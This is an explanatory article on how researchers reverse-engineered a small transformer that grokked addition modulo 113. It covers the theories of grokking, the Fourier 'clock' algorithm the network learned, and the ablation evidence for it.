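# How Grokked Modular Addition Was Reverse-Engineered: From a 2022 Forum Post to an ICLR 2023 Paper

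## Grokking, modular addition and the Fourier transform

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early, keeps failing on unseen examples for a long time, and then abruptly starts getting those right too. The pattern became known in January 2022 from small networks that learned arithmetic from examples. That August, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum posted on an online forum an analysis of one such network, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that had learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. They found that the network turned the numbers into waves and combined the waves using trigonometric identities. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), a rewritten version by Nanda, Chan and three colleagues, appeared at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning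 conferences, and became a model for later studies of small networks.

### The discovery of grokking

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on a set of training examples. Researchers hold back other examples, called the validation or test set, to check how well the network does on examples it wasn't trained on.

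In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to complete the tables of operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. The network received a random share of the entries, each of the form a ∘ b = c, and had to fill in the rest. Each number was represented by a bare symbol, which didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4. The network had to learn any such structure from the entries.

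Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy climbed to nearly 100% within the first thousand steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed around chance for 100,000 steps and came near 100% only towards the millionth. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 as the network grew more confident in its wrong answers on the unseen pairs, and then it fell. Stopping at step 10,000, as the usual advice about overfitting recommends, would have ended the run before the network generalized.

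The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For the table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries in the training set, Power and colleagues found that removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With much larger shares, the training and validation curves moved nearly together, with little delay. For some operations, the network never generalised within the steps allowed. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed even when trained on 95% of the table.

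This is puzzling because two different settings of the weights can give the right answer on every training pair. One works as a lookup table, returning the stored answer for each training pair and something arbitrary for every other pair. The other carries out division. The training loss drives the changes to the weights, but it does not distinguish between the two. (The loss never reaches zero, and a network can always lower it a little by scaling up its outputs, but both solutions allow this.) Once training has arrived at the lookup table, there seems to be no reason for it to leave, let alone after a hundred thousand steps in which nothing useful seemed to happen.

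Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, may help break the tie. In most of the OpenAI experiments the fraction was one part in a thousand. A weight then survives only if the loss keeps pushing it back up, so if division needs smaller weights than the lookup table does, weight decay favours division. It was the most effective intervention that Power and colleagues tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. It can hardly be the full explanation, though, because the division run generalised without it. They had left it out of that run to show how late generalisation can begin.

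### Four explanations from 2022

By the middle of 2022 at least four explanations were on offer, and they do not all answer the same question.

Beren Millidge's blog post *Grokking Grokking* (2022) proposed that grokking is a random walk. A network with far more weights than it needs has a connected region of weight settings that fit the training examples perfectly. Training reaches this region at an arbitrary point, where the network almost certainly does badly on unseen examples. The loss then gives no direction, but the weights keep moving because each step uses a small random batch of examples and so gets the slope slightly wrong. They wander until they reach a part of the region where the network generalises. Weight decay shortens the search by keeping the weights close to zero, provided that the settings that generalise lie there.

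Millidge labelled this speculation, and in an *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) he conceded that he had not explained why a random drift should tend towards the good patches and remain in them. There was also an awkward fact in the original experiments: some networks had generalised, given enough data, when every step used the whole training set and there was no batch noise to do the wandering. (Much later Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, derived a slow drift after the fit from weight decay alone, without any noise.)

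In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) at MIT traced a network's ability to generalise to its embeddings, the learned vectors that represent the input numbers. Their toy model adds two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose that 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, so that the four embeddings form a parallelogram, the decoder receives the same input for both pairs, and a network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 also gets 5 + 9 right. With enough training pairs, enough parallelograms form to fix the arrangement of all the embeddings, and the network can then complete the rest of the addition table. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that this requires about 40% of the table, and trained networks showed the same threshold. In a transformer that learned addition modulo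 53, the embeddings formed a circle just as validation accuracy reached 100%.

On this account, the delay occurs because the decoder learns too fast and memorises the training data before the embeddings have any structure. Liu and colleagues found grokking in a band of training settings between those where the model generalises quickly and those where it only memorises, and suspected that bad tuning was the main cause.

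In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues at Apple (2022) studied runs without weight decay. They noticed a cycle late in training with Adam and similar optimisers, which adapt the step size for each weight separately. The weights of the last layer grow rapidly, the training loss spikes, the growth levels off, and after a while it starts again. Without explicit regularisation (weight decay or some other penalty on complicated solutions), grokking occurred almost only at the onset of these "slingshots". When the group raised a small constant in Adam's update rule that matters when gradients are tiny, both the slingshots and grokking disappeared. With the largest value, the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps. This suggests that slingshots contribute to grokking, but the constant affects every late update, not just those during slingshots, so the experiment does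 not quite isolate the cause.

The fourth explanation came from a different task. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities, where the input is a string of n bits and the answer depends on whether the number of ones among k particular bits is even or odd. A guess with any of the k positions wrong does no better than chance, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops, which looks like blind search.

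Training did not find the solution by blind search. A blind search would be most likely to succeed at the very start, so some lucky runs would have finished early, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on the random order of the examples. Throughout the flat stretch, training gradually amplified the weights on the k relevant bits. Barak and colleagues used the term "progress measure" for a quantity that tracks such movement and predicts when the network will succeed. Their main experiments used fresh examples at every step, so there was nothing to memorise, but smaller fixed training sets did produce grokking. These results are strong evidence against random search for parities, but they applied to modular addition only by analogy.

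### Reverse-engineering a network

None of these accounts specifies what a transformer computes once it has grokked. Liu and colleagues came closest with their circle, but their theory of how embeddings develop leaves out the decoder. Finding out requires reverse-engineering the network, which means recovering from its weights an algorithm that a person could write down, then checking that the network runs it. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares this to working backwards from a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions.

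The attempt to do this is called mechanistic interpretability, and it had some successes by 2022. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced circuits in an image-recognition network, such as the one that assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers read a curve detector's algorithm off the network's weights and used it to rebuild the detector by hand. In language models, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found induction heads, which look up an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. It found them only in small transformers without MLP layers, the part that had proved hard to analyze.

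### Addition on a clock

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 is 14, and subtracting 12 leaves 2. Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 from any sum that reaches 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, few enough to test a network on every one.

On the dial, the number a is the angle 2πa/113, where 2π is a full turn. Adding numbers means adding their angles, and since a full turn leaves the hand where it was, the hand ends up pointing to the remainder of the sum after division by 113. Addition still works if consecutive numbers are placed k marks apart, with a at the angle 2πka/113. The frequency k is the number of times the hand goes round as a runs once through the numbers. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers share a mark.

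### A one-layer transformer

The network that Nanda and Lieberum reverse-engineered receives three symbols, "a", "b" and "=", and outputs its answer at the "=". It computes the answer in four stages.

The network first embeds each input number *a*. It takes *a* as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place for *a*, and multiplying this list by the embedding matrix selects the column of weights for *a*. Because this is a lookup, each entry of the embedding can be any function of *a*, including a cosine. The network also adds a learned vector that marks the symbol's position in the input.

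Attention comes next, and it is the only stage that moves information between positions. An attention head at the "=" position assigns each of the three symbols a share. The shares depend on the symbols and add up to one. The head multiplies the vectors at the three positions by its own matrix, averages the results according to the shares, and adds that average to the vector at "=". Several heads do this in parallel. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream, since each part of a transformer reads from it and adds its output to it.

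Each neuron in the MLP layer computes a weighted sum of the entries of the vector at "=" and then applies ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. More matrices then turn the neurons' outputs into logits, one score for each candidate answer from 0 to 112. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. During training, a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability.

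Nearly all of this is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. The exceptions are attention and ReLU, so if the algorithm has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, it must do so there.

### The Fourier transform of a list and of a table

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of P numbers as a sum of waves. For odd P, the waves are a constant, plus a cosine and a sine for each frequency from 1 to (P − 1)/2. Frequencies k and P − k have the same cosine, so the higher ones add nothing new. There are therefore P waves in total, so P = 113 gives 56 frequencies and 113 waves. The list can always be recovered from the amounts of each wave, so no information is lost.

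For example, with P = 5, the list 5, 3.618, 1.382, 1.382, 3.618 has an average of 3, which is the amount of the constant. The cosine of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 5, and dividing by P/2 = 2.5 gives an amount of 2. The same calculation gives zero for the cosine of frequency 2, whose values are 1, −0.809, 0.309, 0.309, −0.809, and for the sines of both frequencies. The list is therefore 3 + 2cos(2πx/5).

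By contrast, the list 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 equals 1 + 2cos(2πx/5) + 2cos(4πx/5), which contains every frequency in the same amount. A periodic list is concentrated on a few frequencies, whereas an isolated value, such as a single memorised answer, is spread over all of them.

For a table with a row for each a and a column for each b, one transforms along the rows and then along the columns. The building blocks are now products of a wave in a and a wave in b, and there are P² of them for the P² cells. Here is the table of cos(2π(a + b)/5), to two decimals:

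| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| a = 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| a = 2 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| a = 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| a = 4 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

Only two of the 25 possible products have nonzero coefficients: cos(2πa/5)cos(2πb/5), with coefficient 1, and sin(2πa/5)sin(2πb/5), with coefficient −1. These match the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, where x = 2πa/5 and y = 2πb/5.

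The same operation applies to anything inside the transformer. A single neuron's output, for instance, has one value for every pair of inputs, so it forms a table of 12,769 cells, which the transform turns into 12,769 amounts. If the output had no periodic structure, we would expect those amounts to be spread widely. When nearly all of them are close to zero, the output consists mostly of a few waves. This pattern was Nanda and colleagues' first clue to the algorithm.

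## The algorithm the network learned

### The mainline network

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) and the ICLR paper reverse-engineer the same trained network, which the ICLR paper calls the mainline model. The network adds numbers modulo 113. It represents each symbol as a vector with 128 entries. Its attention layer has four heads that each work with vectors of 32 entries, and its MLP layer has 512 neurons. In total, it has about 227,000 weights.

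The network has no LayerNorm, a step in most transformers that rescales each vector to a standard size. Lieberum had found that a one-layer transformer groks modular addition without it. Leaving it out makes the network easier to reverse-engineer, because everything outside attention and ReLU is then plain matrix arithmetic.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830 sums, and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Each epoch was a single step on the whole set, so there was no batch noise. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. AdamW multiplies these two settings, so weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step, as in most of the OpenAI experiments. The network soon fitted its training pairs, and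 it generalised after around 10,000 epochs.

The trained network is simpler than its design in two ways. First, the "=" position gives only 0.1 to 0.4% of its attention to itself on average, so each head in effect divides its attention between a and b. Second, the logits depend almost entirely on the neurons, because the direct route from the vector at "=" to the logits, which bypasses the MLP layer, contributes little. One can therefore multiply the two matrices that come after the neurons into a single matrix, with one weight from each of the 512 neurons to each of the 113 candidate answers.

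### From numbers to angles and back

Nanda and colleagues named the learned procedure the Fourier multiplication algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) renamed it the Clock algorithm, and most later papers use that name. The algorithm represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles using the coordinates of the corresponding points. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, so the number a has the angle wa.

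The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the hand on the dial, and does the same for b. As Nanda pointed out in an interview on the podcast AXRP, the network only needs the cosine at 113 points, so its lookup table can store those values, which is easier than computing the cosine of an arbitrary number. The cosine can be spread across the vector's 128 entries, as long as some fixed weighted sum of them equals cos(wa) for every a. Such a weighted sum is called a direction, and one vector can hold many quantities in different directions.

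The attention and MLP layers then multiply the waves in a by the waves in b. There are four products: cos(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb). Adding and subtracting them gives the coordinates of the hand after it has turned through both angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Angles wrap around, as on a clock, so the network gets the remainder without a separate calculation. Adding 113 to a + b adds exactly k full turns to the angle, so 130 and 17 have the same cosine and the same sine. The network has no step that checks whether the sum has reached 113 or subtracts 113.

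It still has to get from an angle to an answer. It does so by scoring every candidate c from 0 to 112 with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

Nanda describes this as turning the hand back by c. If c is the right answer, the hand returns to where it started and the cosine is 1. For any other c, the hand stops at a different mark and the cosine is smaller.

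The third identity also contains products, but these are easy to compute because the candidate c is not an input. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, which training can build into the matrix between the neurons and the logits. A matrix can multiply by fixed numbers, add and subtract, so this one can carry out everything after the four products. Those four products are the only hard step in the algorithm, because each multiplies two quantities that both change with the input.

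### A worked sum

Take 50 + 80. The ordinary sum is 130, and the remainder is 17.

At frequency 14, the number 50 sits at 14 × 50 = 700 marks round a dial of 113 marks. That is six full turns and 22 marks, so the hand points to 22/113 of a turn. For 80 the count is 1,120, or nine turns and 103 marks. The coordinates are:

- for 50, cosine 0.34 and sine 0.94;
- for 80, cosine 0.85 and sine −0.53.

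The first identity gives 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) = 0.79, and the second gives 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (−0.53) = 0.62. These are the coordinates of the mark at 12/113 of a turn. Adding the marks directly gives the same position, since 22 + 103 = 125, which is 12 marks past a full turn. The number 17 is at this mark because 14 × 17 = 238, which is two full turns plus 12 marks.

The matrix then scores the candidates. For c = 17, the stored coordinates are also 0.79 and 0.62, so the score is the sum of their squares, 1. For c = 18, the hand is off by 14 marks, so the score drops to 0.71.

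### Why one frequency is not enough

The candidate 25 scores much closer to 17 than 18 does, although 18 is the nearer number. At frequency 14, a difference of 8 moves the hand by 14 × 8 = 112 marks, one short of a full turn. So 25 is one mark away from 17 on the dial, and it scores 0.998.

Every frequency has this problem because the 113 numbers fill all 113 marks, so the right answer always has a neighbour on each side that scores 0.998. The network would still choose correctly, since the right answer scores 1, but it would not be confident. When scores are converted into probabilities, the ratio between two candidates' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores. To make the right answer e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable as its neighbour, the network would have to multiply its one wave by about 6,500, which would raise the difference to 10. Such a large multiplier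 needs large weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking.

The mainline network instead adds up the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. Each frequency arranges the numbers differently round the dial, so different numbers sit next to the right answer. These neighbours differ from the right answer by 8 at frequency 14, by 42 at frequency 35, and by 11 at frequency 41. A difference of 8 barely moves the hand at frequency 14 but moves it nearly half a turn at frequency 35, where 25 scores −0.990.

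Here are the scores of four candidates for 50 + 80, with all five waves counted equally:

| Frequency | 17 (correct) | 18 (off by 1) | 25 (off by 8) | 33 (off by 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

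The waves all peak together at the right answer, 17 (constructive interference), and partly cancel everywhere else. The strongest of the 112 wrong candidates are 1 and 33, each 16 away from 17, where the waves sum to only about 2.6, compared with 5 at 17. With that gap of 2.4, multiplying each wave by a little over 4 makes the right answer 22,000 times as probable as either of them.

In a trained network, some waves count more than others. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which finds the same steps in a transformer that learned modular multiplication, gives each frequency its own amplitude A. In the notation for addition, the logit for c is the sum of A·cos(w(a + b − c)) over the key frequencies. Unequal amplitudes change the totals in the table, but the right answer still gets the full sum of the amplitudes and every other candidate gets less.

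The task doesn't favour these five frequencies over others, since any frequency from 1 to 56 places the numbers on separate marks. The choice seems to depend on the random starting weights. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same settings but different random seeds, each learned a different set of three or four key frequencies. Nanda did not know why the mainline network's embedding also contains a sixth frequency, 31, which the later layers hardly use.

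### Why the embeddings plot as circles

The algorithm also explains the circle that Liu and colleagues had seen in their transformer's embeddings. Zhong and colleagues saw circles again in their networks, which added modulo 59.

An embedding has too many dimensions to draw, so researchers usually project it onto its first two principal components, the two directions in which the vectors vary most. In a network that runs this algorithm, nearly all the variation lies in the directions that hold cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the key frequencies. If the top two components are the cosine and sine of one frequency, each number a is plotted at (cos(wa), sin(wa)), so the points lie on a circle.

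The plot shows only a small part of the arrangement. In the mainline network, each number has a place on five circles, one for each key frequency. These circles take up ten of the 128 directions, although all 113 waves would have fit. The numbers also don't go around the circle in numerical order. On the circle for frequency 14, for example, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105. If the top two components come from different frequencies, the plot shows a more tangled curve, even though the network may be running the same algorithm.

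### Multiplication in the attention heads

The mainline network multiplies waves in both of the places where it can, attention and ReLU.

An attention head outputs a weighted average whose weights depend on the input, so it multiplies one input-dependent quantity by another. The scoring position always holds the symbol "=", so each head has a fixed list C of 113 scores, one for each possible number. It gives a the score C(a) and b the score C(b). If we leave out "=" itself, the share of attention that goes to a depends only on C(a) − C(b). As this difference increases, the share rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, reaching one half when the two scores are equal.

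Nanda and colleagues found that in each head the list C is close to a wave of a single frequency. They also found that a straight line fits the S-shaped curve well over the range of differences that occur, roughly −5 to 5. This is a little surprising, because the curve is nearly flat at both ends of that range. Put together, the two findings give a simple formula for the share that goes to a:

½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

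For head 0, the frequency is 35, α is −0.26 and β is −0.14. For the pair 50 and 80, the formula gives attention shares of about 66% on 50 and 34% on 80.

To see where the products come from, suppose that β is zero and that the head passes on cos(wa) from the first position and cos(wb) from the second. Its output is their average, weighted by the shares:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

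Expanding the square gives cos²(wa) + cos²(wb) − 2cos(wa)cos(wb), and the last term is one of the four products. If the head passes on sines instead, the second part becomes α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb)). This expands to −α·sin(w(a + b)) plus terms that involve only a or only b, so a single head can produce the sine of the sum directly.

This only works if the waves that the head passes on have the same frequency as the wave in its attention. Two of the four heads meet that condition:

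| Head | Frequency of its attention | Frequencies it passes on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 | Multiplies |
| 1 | 42 | All five | Amplifies |
| 2 | 52 | 52 | Multiplies |
| 3 | 42 | All five | Amplifies |

Heads 1 and 3 work as a pair. Their attention waves are almost exact opposites, so whatever share head 1 gives to a, head 3 gives to b. Both pass on nearly the same thing, which we can write as v(a) and v(b). If head 1 gives a the share s, the two outputs add up to

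s·v(a) + (1 − s)·v(b) + (1 − s)·v(a) + s·v(b) = v(a) + v(b)

The shares cancel, as do any products, leaving the original waves at all five key frequencies. The two heads add these waves to the vector at "=". Nanda and colleagues speculate that the network uses the two heads to make the waves larger again because weight decay pushes the embedding towards small values.

### Multiplication in the neurons

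Since heads 0 and 2 multiply only at frequencies 35 and 52, the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come almost entirely from the MLP layer. Nanda had thought attention was the obvious place to multiply and was very surprised that the network used ReLU. ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero, which does not look much like multiplication.

Consider a neuron whose weighted sum is 0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb). When cos(wa) is 1, raising cos(wb) from −1 to 1 raises the neuron's output from 0.5 to 2.5, a change of 2. When cos(wa) is −1, the same rise in cos(wb) takes the sum from −1.5 to 0.5. ReLU cuts off the negative part, so the output goes only from 0 to 0.5. The effect of one wave therefore depends on the value of the other, and that can't happen if the output is just the two waves added together. The output must contain something like their product. Nanda and Lieberum give the approximation

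ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695cos(wa) + 0.695cos(wb) + 0.43cos(wa)cos(wb)

The approximation is fairly rough. When both cosines are 1, it gives 2.53 instead of the true value of 2.5, and when both are −1, it gives −0.25 instead of 0.

A neuron like this produces the product along with a good deal that the algorithm has no use for. In the mainline network most neurons belong to a cluster that works at a single key frequency. The output of each neuron in a cluster is close to a mixture of nine terms: a constant, the four single waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the four products. The matrix that leads to the logits picks up just two combinations of these, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The constant and the single waves cancel when the matrix adds up the neurons. (Nanda and Lieberum also found a group of neurons that belong to no frequency and are always active,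 so that ReLU has no effect on them. Its purpose was unclear.)

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that such cancellation can leave the correct remainder in a network with one layer of ReLU neurons and no attention. Each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b of the same frequency, each shifted by its own random amount, φ₁ and φ₂. The neuron's weight to candidate c is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network gives the correct remainder tends to 1.

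This works because, averaged over all possible shifts, the constant, the single waves and the distortions from ReLU contribute nothing to any logit. Only a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)) remains, which is the same score that the Fourier multiplication algorithm assigns. The multiple is 4/(3π²), or about 0.135, for each neuron. So a layer of ReLU neurons can do all the multiplying if it is wide enough and its shifts are well spread. The proof uses hand-chosen weights, though, so it doesn't establish whether the mainline network's 512 neurons do it this way.

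Researchers still disagree about how much of the multiplication attention does and how much ReLU does. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) find that the neurons in networks of this type receive something close to a plain sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, which would mean that ReLU does nearly all the multiplying. Other critics object that the ICLR paper never really explained the MLP layer.

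## The evidence that the network uses this algorithm

A network could get every sum right using any of many algorithms, so its accuracy is weak evidence for any particular one. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for traces of the Fourier multiplication algorithm inside the mainline network. They found waves at every stage of the computation and matched the weights between the neurons and the logits to the third identity. They also fitted formulas to individual neurons and attention heads. Finally, they deleted or replaced parts of the computation (ablation) to see whether performance changed as it should if the network uses this algorithm.

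### Waves at every stage

Each of the embedding's 128 entries takes 113 values, one for each input number. Nanda's group took the Fourier transform of each entry's list of values and combined the amounts at each frequency across the 128 lists. The combined amount was close to zero at all but six of the 56 frequencies. Those six were the five key frequencies and frequency 31.

The same frequencies appear later in the network. Across all input pairs, the share of attention that head 0 gives to a repeats at frequency 35, and the output of the first neuron repeats at frequency 42. The logits form 113 tables over the input pairs, one for each candidate answer. When the group took the Fourier transform of these tables and combined the results, only 20 of the 12,769 components were large. These were the four products of sines and cosines at each of the five key frequencies.

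In *Grokking Modular Addition*, Balcells (2024) loaded the saved weights of the same network, repeated much of the analysis and found the same five frequencies in the neurons.

This pattern can hardly be chance, but Nanda and colleagues call it only suggestive. It shows which quantities the network works with, but not what the network does with them. Zhong and colleagues later found networks that start from the same waves and combine them differently. Even the 20 products in the logits don't establish which algorithm the network uses, because the same four products can make either cos(w(a + b)) or cos(w(a − b)), depending on the signs and sizes of their coefficients.

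### From the neurons to the answer

If the network uses this algorithm, each neuron's weights to the logits, taken in order from candidate c = 0 to 112, should be a weighted sum of just ten waves, cos(wc) and sin(wc) at each of the five key frequencies w. The matrix from neurons to logits should therefore have rank 10, although its shape allows a rank of up to 113.

Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from those ten waves alone. The difference between the original and rebuilt matrices had a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) under 0.55% of the original's. So the logits depend on the 512 neurons almost entirely through ten weighted sums of their outputs.

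The algorithm also predicts what those ten sums are. The one that feeds cos(wc) should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)), and the one that feeds sin(wc) a multiple of sin(w(a + b)). The group computed each sum for every pair of inputs and transformed the resulting table. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

44.6cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6sin(wa)sin(wb) ≈ 44.1cos(w(a + b))

The minus sign and the nearly equal coefficients match the first identity. The paper measures how close the match is by the fraction of variance explained, which is 100% if a formula reproduces all of a quantity's variation and 0% if it does no better than the quantity's average. A single wave in a + b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in each of the ten sums.

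Next, they approximated the logits by a sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) terms over the key frequencies. The formula had only five free parameters, the amplitudes, but explained 95% of the variance in the 113 × 113 × 113 (about 1.44 million) logits. Replacing the real logits with these approximations reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

*Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of notes on the paper, objects that this evidence shows only that a + b is present by the end of the network, which the network's correct answers had already shown. That seems too harsh, because a network's answer is correct whenever the right candidate scores highest, whatever the order of the other 112 scores. The five-amplitude formula also predicts those other scores, mostly correctly.

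The notes have a better point about how the network computes a + b, since the logits may look the same whichever method it uses. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a network that adds modulo 59 by a different procedure, with its attention fixed at one half on each number. The formula cos(w(a + b − c)) still explained 98% of the variance in its logits, while the formula researchers had derived for that procedure explained only 86%. The 95% figure for the mainline network therefore can't establish how that network multiplies its waves.

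### Single neurons and attention heads

Nanda and colleagues examined the multiplication more closely by fitting each neuron's output with the nine terms available at one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a single key frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. By comparison, the eight wave terms would explain about 0.06% of the variance in a table of 12,769 cells with no structure.

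The code for this step is missing, according to *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model*. Balcells wrote a version that finds the frequency with the most energy in each neuron, and it also assigned 433 neurons to the five key frequencies:

| Frequency | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 14 | 44 |
| 35 | 93 |
| 41 | 145 |
| 42 | 87 |
| 52 | 64 |
| None | 79 |

He reported that the explained variance in the five clusters was 93 to 100%, so a somewhat stricter cut-off would give about the same count.

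The weights leading out of a cluster also have the same frequency as the cluster. For the 44 neurons at frequency 14, the only sizeable components in the matrix that maps neurons to logits are the cosine and sine of frequency 14. The network therefore runs five largely separate calculations in parallel and adds up their scores at the end, as the algorithm requires.

The formula for the attention heads fits even better. With one frequency and two coefficients per head, it explains 97.9 to 99.1% of the variance in the share of attention that goes to a. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve in attention with a straight line, the test loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

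A good fit to a neuron's output describes what comes out of ReLU, but it doesn't explain why ReLU, given these inputs, produces the products in the right proportions. The nine coefficients can also take any values, so only the weighted sums have to obey the first and second identities, not the individual neurons. At this point the notes' author wondered whether the network really uses the identities, which the neuron fits couldn't settle.

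### Removing parts of the computation

A good fit could still miss something that the network's performance depends on. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced parts of the computation with the values they would have if the network followed the algorithm exactly, and measured the loss again. For comparison, a network that gave all 113 possible answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

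| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons' outputs | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten weighted sums of the neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten weighted sums | 5.27 |

The last row mostly confirms that the matrix to the logits has rank 10, although it looks the most dramatic because the network ends up worse than guessing. The matrix contains hardly anything besides those ten sums, so removing them leaves the logits with almost no information, and we would expect a loss near 4.73. The excess over 4.73 presumably means that what little remains favours wrong candidates.

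When the group deleted any one of the five key frequencies from the logits, the loss rose significantly, but deleting any of the other 51 did not raise it. Balcells ran a similar test by leaving out one cluster of neurons at a time. The loss was 0.0002 without the cluster for frequency 14 and 0.024 without the one for frequency 52, roughly 1,000 and 120,000 times the original loss. Even a loss of 0.024, however, corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the right answer.

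So the network needs each key frequency to be extremely confident, but much less to answer correctly. This is expected if the network uses the algorithm, because every wave peaks at the right answer, and when one is removed, the sum of the other four is still highest there. If the five parts of the procedure depended on one another, removing one would have damaged the network's answers much more.

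### Why deleting the unexplained part helps

In four of these tests, counting the formula with five amplitudes, removing everything that the algorithm doesn't account for improved the network's performance. Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits, for example, left 40 of the 12,769 waves and cut the loss by 70%.

Some of what is removed is probably left over from memorisation. Nanda observed that even after grokking, the loss is lower on training pairs than on unseen pairs, so the network must retain some memory of the training set. On unseen pairs, these leftovers raise or lower the scores more or less at random.

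Random changes to the logits raise the average loss even if they help as often as they hurt. If the right answer's logit is 15 above that of its only close competitor, the loss is about e⁻¹⁵, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. If the leftovers widen that gap by 2 on half of the pairs and narrow it by 2 on the other half, the loss becomes the average of e⁻¹⁷ and e⁻¹³, which is 1.15 × 10⁻⁶, nearly four times as much. Deleting leftovers of this size would reduce the loss by 73%, close to what the group measured.

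According to Balcells, the improvement is consistent with the network relying only on the key frequencies but doesn't prove it. An increase in loss would have been evidence against the hypothesis. This assessment seems about right, and there are reasons not to draw a stronger conclusion.

One reason for caution about the 70% drop in loss is that the losses are so small. When Nanda and colleagues removed the direct route that bypasses the MLP layer, the loss rose to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, almost four times the original, while accuracy stayed the same. They judged that they could ignore this increase because the baseline was so small. The 70% drop is a change of similar size, a factor of about 3.3 from the same baseline, so it is hard to count it as confirmation while ignoring the increase.

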